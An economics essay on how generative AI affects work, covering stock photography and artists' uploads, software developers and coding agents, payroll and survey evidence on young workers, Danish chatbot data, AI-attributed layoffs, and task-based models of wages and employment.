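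Getty's decision is a little surprising. The companies had expected to save $150–200 million a year, mostly in their stock businesses, and they had once described Shutterstock's editorial business as peripheral. Getty may have wanted to get out of a deal for a company whose main business was shrinking, though that is a guess.

### Artists' uploads after image generators arrived

Agency revenue measures what customers spend, but not how the people who make the pictures respond. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies this by comparing posts on Pixiv, a large site for anime- and manga-style art, from before and after the launch of a prominent image generator. It focuses on the artists already on the site who didn't adopt AI as their main tool, which was most of them.

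Illustrators uploaded significantly less after the launch, while comic artists were less affected. Unlike a single illustration, a comic needs characters and style that match from one panel to the next, which early image generators were bad at. Newer generators are much better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists have probably lost some of this protection.

Comparing the two groups helps rule out causes that affected the whole site, such as a general fall in visitors. If AI also drew some readers away from comics, the gap between the groups understates the total effect on illustrators.

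The researchers found two reasons for the decline. Illustrations received fewer bookmarks after the launch, and artists need that attention to earn money from their work. Illustrators also cut their uploads more if they drew characters from a series that AI images had flooded, such as Pokémon. Illustrators more exposed to AI began to avoid the tags that AI images often used and drew characters from a wider range of series.

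Some artists may have stopped uploading because they objected to AI, whether or not they had lost any viewers to it. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, by Fu, Ghose and Huang, is evidence that such objections matter. According to NYU Stern's summary, *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026), the study looked at two art platforms before and after they announced opposite policies. Artists became less active on the platform that added an image generator and more active on the one that banned AI art. Their main concerns were being replaced, low-quality work and copyright.

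If artists moved from the first kind of platform to the second, the total amount of art may hardly have changed, so a fall in uploads on one site is weak evidence that people are making less art overall. The Pokémon result is harder to explain this way, since a general objection to AI should affect artists whatever they draw. But artists may have been angriest where AI images were most visible.

Neither study measures sales of stock pictures. Pixiv is mostly a place to show work to fans, and its artists don't depend on royalties from a stock agency.

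### Fewer sales, more pictures and lower prices

Contributors' earnings can fall because customers buy less, because more pictures compete for the same sales, or because each sale pays less. Let $D$ be the number of paid downloads, $r$ the average royalty on each, and $N$ the number of pictures on offer. Then

$$\text{average income per picture} = \frac{r \times D}{N}$$

At Shutterstock, $D$ fell 19% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If $r$ stayed the same and the catalog grew by 25%, the average picture would earn 35% less, and a contributor would need 54% more pictures to earn as much as before. If everyone responded by uploading more, $N$ would rise again, but total sales might not.

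The 25% is an illustration, and the actual growth in $N$ depends partly on each agency's rules. Getty banned AI-generated uploads in September 2022, and Adobe Stock began accepting them three months later. An AI picture uploaded to Adobe Stock raises $N$, while one that a customer generates for a presentation can reduce $D$ at every agency without entering any catalog. The fall in Shutterstock's downloads therefore points to customers turning to AI or a rival rather than to crowding inside its own catalog.

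Lower prices don't explain Shutterstock's recent decline either, since its Content revenue per paid download was about $1.75 in the third quarter of both 2025 and 2026. This figure is rough because subscribers pay whether or not they use all their downloads. It also doesn't measure the share contributors received.

Over a longer period, falling prices greatly reduced photographers' earnings. Traditional agencies often charged hundreds of dollars for a license. iStock, founded in 2000, began selling amateurs' pictures for very little, and Shutterstock made cheap subscriptions common. In 2020 Shutterstock introduced a royalty scale that paid as little as 10 cents per download. A contributor who compares today's royalties with those of 2010 is therefore seeing the effects of competition among agencies and photographers as well as those of AI.

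Shutterstock said in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, that it had seen no "material displacement" of ordinary licensing by AI. Its downloads in the third quarter of 2025 were still almost level with a year earlier. The sharp fall came after that, when image generators had become much better and were available inside widely used software. This timing is consistent with AI being a major cause, but the evidence is weaker than for translation because there is no comparison group.

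There is also no good count of how many contributors have lost their livelihood. Many sell stock pictures alongside other work, so falling royalties don't end a job that official statistics would record. A travel photographer and freelance writer in Lisbon, who runs the blog Brutally Honest Microstock, writes that sales at several smaller agencies have dwindled to "occasional beer money". The photographer has also placed 6,857 pictures with an agency for book covers, where sales remain sporadic.

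### Pictures that still sell

News and sports pictures have held up better than ordinary stock. Getty's Editorial revenue grew 9.2% from a year earlier to $96.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, or 42% of the company's total. Some of that growth depends on the calendar, since the men's soccer World Cup began in June. But Editorial revenue also rose 21.4% in the last quarter of 2025, even though the same quarter of 2024 had included a US presidential election.

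Someone who needs a picture of a happy family for a leaflet usually doesn't care whether the family exists. But a newspaper that wants a picture of a match or a protest needs a record of what happened, so it is paying partly for the photographer to be there. An AI image may look just as good, but it can't be such a record, and publishing it as one would be dishonest.

This protects the product more than it protects photographers in general. One photograph of a goal can serve hundreds of newspapers, and a contributor who photographs office life can't easily get a place on the touchline. The Lisbon photographer expects editorial pictures to become more important to agencies, though not necessarily to pay better, and now concentrates on aerial photography and book covers.

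Advertisers may also keep paying for pictures made by people to avoid legal trouble or embarrassment. In the CMA's survey, customers who hadn't used AI said their main reasons were a lack of authenticity, concerns about licensing, and training on images without consent. The lack of authenticity will matter less if generated images become harder to recognize, and AI companies can deal with the other two by training on licensed pictures.

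Agencies are also trying to combine photographs with AI-generated imagery. In June 2026 Shutterstock (2026) introduced tools that let customers alter existing photographs with AI, and contributors still earn a royalty when a customer licenses the altered version. But a customer who once licensed four photographs to get the same scene in four settings may now need only one.

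## Software developers: what is left when AI writes the code

A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to write code, run it and fix the errors. Unlike an image generator, which gives the customer a finished picture, a coding agent usually gives its work to a software developer, who has to decide whether it is right. At some companies AI now writes nearly all the code, but those companies still employ developers. What happens to their jobs depends on how much work is left for them and how much more software people want.

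### What AI can do in tests and at work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

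The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

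On real work, agents do much worse. In November 2026 OpenAI published OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how its own researchers use them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

| Time the task would take a person | Done without human help, March 2026 | Done without human help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
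| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By METR's 50% standard, the agents' horizon on OpenAI's own work was therefore at most a few hours. Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* using an 80% standard, in which extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The gap probably exists mainly because METR's longest tasks have answers that are easy to check, while many of a researcher's assignments don't. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review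 article, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. But METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. OpenAI's agents also doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months.

### 45 times as much code

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed to sell shares to the public. It reported that Claude had written over 90% of the code contributed to the company's codebase in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The company updated the filing in November as *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

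If Claude wrote 98% of the code, the remaining 2% would still amount, per engineer, to about 90% of an engineer's total output in 2024, so these two figures don't mean that engineers gave up nine-tenths of their old work. Anthropic is producing far more code, and engineers are spending more of their time directing Claude and reviewing what it writes.

Anthropic produces forty-five times as much code as it used to, but METR estimated that it is improving its AI only about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of this speed-up comes from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimate in a forecast discussed below. Writing code was only one of the things that limited Anthropic's output. Part of the gap arises because progress in AI also depends on computing power, which doesn't grow when an agent writes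 code faster. Much of the extra code may also be of little value.

OpenAI's researchers work in a similar way. The company said in September that they run several agents at once, while people set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. Some of this supervision is also shrinking. Anthropic estimates that Claude, overseen by people, led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*).

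AI companies are unusual employers of developers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents, far more than their employer could save on their salaries. A company that spends this much wants more research and will probably keep its researchers. An insurance company that needs its claims software to keep working may prefer to spend less.

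### What happened to developers' jobs

The number of software developers in the US was falling before AI agents could do much. ADP Research, part of the largest US payroll company, found that the country employed fewer developers in January 2024 than in January 2018. The decline was steep among the youngest, with Sivan citing in a newsletter a 20% fall in the number of developers aged 22 to 25 between October 2022 and July 2025.

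That figure comes from the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known study of AI and employment. The three Stanford researchers used ADP's monthly records for millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and followed employment in each group by age. This let them compare young workers with older ones in the same occupations, and with people their own age in less exposed occupations such as nursing aide.

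From late 2022 to September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 6%, while employment of older workers in those occupations grew 6–9%. In less exposed occupations, young workers did about as well as older ones.

Some firms do better than others, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared workers within the same firm in the same month. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed fifth. (The paper's text gives 15 log points, a fall of about 14%.) The estimates for other age groups were much smaller and not statistically significant. Annual salaries followed similar trends across ages and levels of exposure. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks and grew where they mostly use it for help with work they still do.

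In August 2026 the three researchers published an update, *No Widespread Displacement*, with data to June 2026. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was then 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of less exposed workers of the same age, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers still showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses.

The 19% is the fall in young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations relative to the other three, not the share of jobs lost. Their employment fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. A little over half of the gap is an actual fall, and the rest is growth in the less exposed occupations. Most of the fall came from firms hiring fewer young people, and the number who left their jobs changed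 little.

### Interest rates and over-hiring

The main rival explanation is that firms hired too many people when borrowing was cheap and stopped when interest rates rose. MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) calls this the hangover from the post-pandemic hiring boom. Any hiring freeze would show up first among the youngest workers, because everybody aged 22 to 25 leaves that age group within four years and only new hires replace them. The age pattern alone is therefore weak evidence that AI is responsible.

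The timing of the early decline also supports the critics. On SWE-bench, a widely used test of software engineering, AI systems solved 4.4% of problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. The 2023 systems can't have replaced many developers, so something else probably explains most of the fall in developer employment before January 2024.

The decline since then is harder to blame on interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap for young workers kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and for how strongly higher rates affect each occupation or firm. They also argue that over-hiring can't fully explain the later fall, because by November 2022 exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others.

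The comparison within firms removes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm, such as a fall in sales, but not the effect of a mistake that involves only some of a firm's staff. A retailer that hired too many developers in 2021, but the right number of warehouse workers, would cut back on developers for reasons unrelated to AI.

The update also weakens that comparison. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data processing, the estimates that control for each firm's overall hiring still pointed the same way but depended more on technical choices in the calculation. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and some of it predates widespread use of generative AI. It is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, though US government administrative records show broadly similar patterns. The three researchers call their results descriptive and say they can't yet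 tell how much of the gap AI caused.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, offer the main evidence on the other side. They used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with that in earlier summers. Unemployment had not jumped, nor had it risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but don't count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. They found some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations that people can do remotely, which could mean firms are moving jobs abroad.

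Both results can be true. A graduate who can't find work as a developer and becomes a sales assistant is missing from the payroll count of developers but is not unemployed. Comparing 2026 with earlier summers would also understate an effect that had been building since 2023. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young developers since about 2024, though nobody has reliably estimated by how much.

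### The last ten percent

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A year later he described a more hopeful possibility, in which AI automates 90% of a job and "then everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The remaining work would expand to fill the day, and each worker would produce much more. Gans replies that a lawyer in this position might have less legal work to do, so firms would need fewer lawyers.

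The arithmetic is the same in both cases. If AI does 90% of the work on a program and needs no supervision, ten developers can produce ten times as much software, or one can replace the other nine. But AI does need supervision. Let $s$ be the share of the work that AI does, $v$ the time a developer spends directing and reviewing that share, compared with the time it would take to do it by hand, and $Q$ the amount of software people want, compared with before. Starting from 100 developers, the number needed is

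$$L = 100 \times Q\,[(1-s) + s\,v]$$

With $s$ at 90%, this gives:

| Time to direct and review AI's share, compared with doing it by hand | Output per developer | Developers needed if people want the same amount of software | Three times as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 times | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 19 | 57 | 190 |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 33 | 98 | 325 |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 55 | 165 | 550 |

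Demand makes more difference than anything else in the table. If developers' pay were the whole cost of software, the number of jobs would not fall as long as the price elasticity of demand was at least 1, as in weaving. But another copy of a finished program costs almost nothing to make, so a popular app can double its users with few extra developers. The number of jobs therefore depends on how many new programs and changes to old ones people want.

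That demand could be very large. Many small firms still use spreadsheets because they could never afford custom software. The evidence so far is mixed. In the studies of freelance sites that also covered translators, web developers got more work after ChatGPT's release, but postings for automatable writing and coding work fell. More software also doesn't guarantee more work for developers. A shop owner who can get a working stock-keeping program by describing it to an AI model may do that instead of hiring a developer, just as an office worker may generate a picture instead of licensing one.

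Slow review means that each program takes more of a developer's time, but it also keeps software expensive, so customers buy less of it. Anthropic's code increased 45-fold while its rate of progress only doubled, which suggests that review and judgment are already a bottleneck there. The model in which the qualities of a job's tasks multiply together predicts that skill in this remaining work will become more valuable. Developers are also better placed than post-editors, because a computer can run thousands of tests on a program and no such test exists for a novel. But tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, so a program can pass them all and still do the wrong thing.

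All of this assumes that AI doesn't soon do the reviewing as well. If AI did 99% of the work and checking its share took 1% of the time needed to do it by hand, people would have to want about 50 times as much software to keep every developer employed. Lifland and colleagues think AI could reach that point quickly, at least in AI research. They forecast that in 2027 a company would probably rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. People might still add something to a team that had both, but they would do a much smaller part of the job. OpenAI's 25% success rate on one important kind of code is a reason to doubt the date, but its agents' success rates have doubled since March, which makes the date somewhat more plausible.

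Even if the last 10% of the work survives, it may not go to today's developers. AI does best at work that relies on what Brynjolfsson and colleagues call codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. In their data, employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on codified knowledge and rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge learned through practice. For a junior developer, the automated 90% may be nearly the whole job. Gans expects software firms to separate overseeing the AI, talking to clients and technical work, so some of what remains could go to people who have never written code.

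## What happens when AI reaches many occupations at once

A bank teller who lost a job in the 1980s could apply to be a receptionist or an insurance clerk, because cash machines didn't do that work. The optimistic argument depends on such moves, since an occupation can shrink without much lasting harm if the people leaving it can find work the machine can't do. But AI that writes, calculates, programs and answers questions affects receptionists, insurance clerks and software developers at about the same time.

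Some arithmetic shows why breadth matters. Let $E$ be the share of all workers whose occupations a technology reaches, and $d$ the share of those workers that it displaces. If everyone displaced finds work elsewhere, the other occupations have to grow by

$$\frac{E \times d}{1 - E}$$

Tellers were about 0.5% of US workers in 1980. If cash machines had displaced a quarter of them, other employers would have needed to hire about 0.1% more people to absorb them, an increase too small to notice. The table keeps $d$ at a quarter and assumes that other employers hire 1% more people for each 1% fall in wages.

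| Share of workers in occupations the technology reaches | Growth needed in all other occupations | Fall in wages there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 17% | 14% |
| 60% | 38% | 27% |

The table leaves out the productivity effect, which could cancel the fall in wages. It also assumes that a displaced accountant can do the jobs that remain. The result depends heavily on how many people AI displaces in each occupation it reaches, which economists have begun to measure.

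### What adopting AI did inside American firms

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied the AI that American companies built between 2010 and 2023. They searched résumés for people who developed AI applications at each company, used a language model to extract what each application was for, and matched those descriptions to the O\*NET tasks of the company's occupations to measure each task's exposure to AI. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between tasks), the company's demand for skills related to that task fell by 2%.

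Whether the whole job shrinks depends on two numbers. If $\omega_j$ (omega) is the weight of task $j$ in the job and $\xi_j$ (xi) is its exposure, the mean exposure $m$ and the concentration $c$ are

$$m = \sum_j \omega_j\,\xi_j, \qquad c = \sum_j \omega_j\,(\xi_j - m)^2$$

Suppose two jobs each have four equally important tasks. In the first job, a chatbot does half of every task, so $m$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0. In the second, software does two tasks completely and none of the other two, so $m$ is also 0.5 but $c$ is 0.25. The second worker can move all of the saved time to the two tasks that the software can't do, while the first worker has no such task to move to.

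The data fit this prediction. A one-standard-deviation rise in mean exposure cut an occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while a similar rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5%. Hampole and colleagues give the example of sales managers and telemarketers, who have similar mean exposure to software that automates dealings with customers. The sales managers' exposure is more concentrated, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

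Firms that used more AI also grew faster, in revenue and in employment. This might only mean that successful firms can afford AI, so the researchers looked for differences in AI use that were unrelated to firms' prospects. State Street, a Boston financial company, has long hired from universities in Massachusetts, while its rival BNY Mellon has hired mostly from Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one group of universities happens to produce more AI specialists, the firm that recruits there can adopt AI more cheaply. The growth effect remained when the researchers used only the differences in AI use that came from where firms recruit.

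Within firms, employment in the highly exposed occupations near the top of the pay scale fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed. When the researchers included growth at firms that adopted AI, those occupations' share of total employment rose slightly. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lost nearly 2% of their share. Food preparation workers' share also fell, although AI hardly affected their tasks, because restaurants adopted little AI and grew more slowly.

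These results are less reassuring than they seem. The method compares occupations with each other, and Hampole and colleagues write that it is "silent about level effects". If AI had cut employment by 5% in every occupation, their estimates would look the same. Adopting firms may also have grown partly by taking customers from rivals, as firms that adopted robots did.

The formula also suggests that concentration would offer less protection against a more general technology. If AI does each task either completely or not at all, concentration $c$ equals $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is mean exposure. It rises until AI does half of the job, then falls to zero when AI does all of it. If AI went from doing half of a job's tasks to all of them, mean exposure would double and the protection would disappear. The companies in the study mostly built narrow tools, and the data end before generative AI had spread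 far.

### Two years of chatbots in Denmark

The most detailed evidence on generative AI comes from Denmark, where government records cover every worker's monthly earnings and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked those records to a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers came from 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks, journalists, teachers and software developers. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

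Two years after the release, they found no effect on earnings, hours or wages, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held for people who used a chatbot every day and in each of the 11 occupations. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost staff at the same rates as those that didn't.

Chatbots did change the work itself. About 8% of users whose employers did not promote chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with about 17% of users whose employers did. These tasks included drafting content with AI, checking its output and writing rules for its use. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or clerical work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but too few people moved to affect the average.

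Young workers in exposed occupations lost ground in Denmark, as they have in American payroll data. But the Danish decline was no larger at workplaces that had adopted chatbots, which weakens the case that AI caused it. The American evidence is also mixed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) contrasts the payroll results with a 2025 study by Chandar, one of the economists who produced them. That study found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's household survey.

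The Danish comparison can't detect a loss that falls equally on adopters and non-adopters. If a client writes its own advertisements with ChatGPT, the marketing agency loses the work whether or not its staff use chatbots. The records also stop in December 2024, when AI could reliably do only short tasks. I would be surprised if a null result from that period were very informative about agents that work for hours without help.

 

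Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey of employers by Yotzov and colleagues, with results similar to those from the Danish records. Most firms had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or on revenue per worker.

### Layoffs and unemployment in the United States

American employers now blame AI for more of their layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that companies announce and the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) attributed 54,694 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025. The figure for the same months of 2026 was 142,393, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the firm's latest count. In November 2026 alone, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, which was 28% of all cuts announced that month and more than 16 times October's figure.

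The companies giving this reason now include "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies", according to the firm's Andy Challenger, quoted in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record.

Even so, 142,393 is less than one in a thousand American jobs. Announced cuts from all causes fell 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), though more than half of that fall came from government, which had cut unusually many jobs in 2025. The AI count is also a poor measure. It can be too high, because a company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, and it leaves out companies that quietly stop hiring graduates.

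The national figures show no wave of unemployment. The rate was 4% in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, according to Associated Press' *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. But hotels, restaurants and bars lost more than 26,000, and AI does little of their work. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Unemployment was low partly because 178,000 people left the workforce, and people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed.

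Pay looks weaker than employment. Hourly wages rose 3% in the year to November, the smallest gain in almost six years, while prices rose 3.8% in the year to October. Displaced workers crowding into other jobs would hold down real wages without raising unemployment, but so would an ordinary burst of inflation, and these figures are not enough to tell the two apart.

### What became of the telephone operators

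National totals can also hide what happens to the people whose work disappears. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the telephone operators whom AT&T replaced with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940. Operators mostly connected local calls, and the switches took over nearly all of that work. AT&T converted its exchanges at different times, so they could compare cities that had the new switches with cities that didn't yet.

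Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young American women. Yet young women who reached working age after their city's conversion were as likely to have a job as those elsewhere. More of them became secretaries and typists, and more worked in restaurants and other services.

Feigenbaum and Gross followed women who were already operators through the census and found that ten years later they were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation, or not working, than similar women in cities that hadn't converted. Automation therefore harmed existing operators even though it left overall employment of young women intact, so a study that counted only jobs would have missed the harm.

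The case of the telephone operators is encouraging about later generations, but their recovery depended on offices needing more typists and secretaries. If one technology had automated both the switchboard and typing, they would have lost that option and been left with restaurant work. Speed also mattered. AT&T took more than twenty years to automate its switchboards, which gave many girls time to choose a different job before they started work.

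### Fewer jobs or lower pay

An occupation can lose jobs while its pay rises, or gain jobs while its pay falls. In *Expertise* (2025), Autor and Thompson explain both patterns by which tasks automation removes. In their model, experts can do the work of less expert people, but not the other way round.

Suppose for simplicity that 100 workers are spread evenly over ten levels of expertise, and that a job requires the average level of its tasks. A job with one task at level 2 and another at level 7 requires 4.5, so the 60 workers at level 5 and above can do it. If a machine takes over the level 7 task, the requirement falls to 2 and 90 workers qualify. More people compete for the job, so pay falls, and employers may hire more workers. If the machine takes over the level 2 task instead, the requirement rises to 7, only 40 workers qualify, and their pay rises.

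Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over the accounting clerks' simpler work, such as routine bookkeeping, and left the problems that needed judgment. The number of accounting clerks fell and their pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, and their numbers rose while their pay fell. The same pattern holds across occupations over four decades. Employment also depends on how much work remains, so an occupation that loses its expert tasks can still shrink if too little is left for people to do.

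AI can shut beginners out of an occupation by removing the easy work, as it has for some developers. It can also remove the expert work, as it did for translators who now edit machine translations, so that the job survives but pays less.

AI also affects people within the same occupation differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) starts from the fact that two people with the same job title can be good at different parts of it. Suppose a lawyer's pay is the square root of the product of two skills, reading documents and dealing with clients. One lawyer scores 4 on documents and 1 on clients, and a colleague scores 1 and 4, so both earn 2. After AI takes over the documents, pay depends only on skill with clients. The first lawyer then earns 1 and the second earns 4, leaving aside any change in pay that affects all lawyers alike.

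To estimate how common such differences are, Freund and Mann used a long-running American survey that follows people from job to job. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their first wage helps to estimate their coding skill, and their second, after accounting for coding, helps to estimate their writing skill. Freund and Mann then simulated automating the tasks most exposed to language models. In the simulation, office and administrative workers who were best at processing information left and took large pay cuts, while those who were better with customers or at coordinating work stayed and earned more. The people who gained most moved into these jobs after AI took over the tasks they were bad at.

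Freund and Mann hold the price of each occupation's output fixed. This isolates the change in tasks but leaves out the effects of many occupations changing at once. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, let prices and wages adjust across the whole economy. In their model, AI can automate a task, make people faster at it, or *simplify* it so that it takes less skill. In their middle scenario, average wages rise 28%, and the gap between high and low earners (the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th) narrows by 24%. Administrative jobs decline, while construction and manufacturing become more important.

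The occupations that gain the most workers are often the ones whose relative pay falls most, because simpler work lets more people in. This agrees with Autor and Thompson. The 28% average gain is much less certain. It shrinks to 0.3% when Althoff and Reichardt add the costs of learning to use AI, which are highest for less skilled workers. The basic model also assumes that every worker chooses an occupation, so it is a poor guide to whether there will be enough jobs.

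### When AI can also do the new tasks

In all of these models, people still have tasks to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect depends on people being better than machines at new tasks. A power loom couldn't mend its own broken threads, and a mechanical switch couldn't type letters. But an AI system that can learn almost any office task may be able to do a new one as soon as somebody thinks of it.

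In the earlier example of their model, new tasks raised the share of tasks that people do from 50% back to 60%. If AI does those new tasks too, the share stays at 50%. Creating more new tasks doesn't raise it, because a machine does each new task while an old one disappears.

The new work in Danish offices doesn't settle whether automating tasks destroys jobs. People began drafting with AI, checking its output and writing rules for its use while the models still needed supervision, and a better model could do all of these tasks.

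**Scarce computing power.** One reply is that people can keep a job even if AI is better at it, provided that computing power is scarce enough to be worth more elsewhere. Althoff and Reichardt's model states the condition for using a machine. With $R$ the price of an hour of computing, $\phi$ (phi) the amount of a task it completes, $w$ the hourly wage and $x$ the amount a person completes in an hour, people keep the task only if

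$$w < \frac{R\,x}{\phi}$$

Suppose an hour of computing can do either two hours of a receptionist's work or $500 worth of medical research. Using it at the front desk means giving up $250 of research for each hour of reception work, so a person who earns $25 an hour is much cheaper. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which also explains why a surgeon who types quickly hires a typist.

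The principle implies that people will have something useful to do, but not that the work will pay a living wage. If computing becomes so plentiful that its best remaining use is worth $50 an hour, a receptionist can earn at most $25 an hour. If that use is worth only $10, the limit is $5. The reply therefore holds only while valuable uses for computing grow about as fast as its supply. Althoff and Reichardt assume that machines are always cheaper for any task they can do, which amounts to assuming that the reply fails.

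**Demand for human service.** People may also value having a human nurse, teacher or waiter for its own sake. As AI makes other things cheaper, they would have more money to spend on such services, and better AI could not replace the human part. This seems right for some work, but tastes change, as when Americans got used to elevators without operators.

The amount of such work also matters. If displaced office workers crowd into care and hospitality, pay there falls, as in the table at the start. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model an economy where AI only helps people. They find that wage inequality depends on how concentrated workers are in a narrow set of tasks, and that thinly staffed tasks become bottlenecks that hold back the whole economy. Training people for those tasks would reduce both the inequality and the bottlenecks,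 unless AI becomes able to do the tasks first.

Firms take years to reorganize their work around a new technology. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the Danish results to the early decades of computers, when companies spent heavily on training and new procedures before productivity rose. Slow change gives workers time to retire or retrain, and lets young people avoid the shrinking occupations.

But a delay does not prevent displacement, and it may be shorter this time, because workers have taken up chatbots faster than any earlier technology and firms founded around AI have no old procedures to replace. The Danish survey suggests that much of the preparation has already happened. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, offered training and had their own chatbots, 93% of workers had used a chatbot by the end of 2024.
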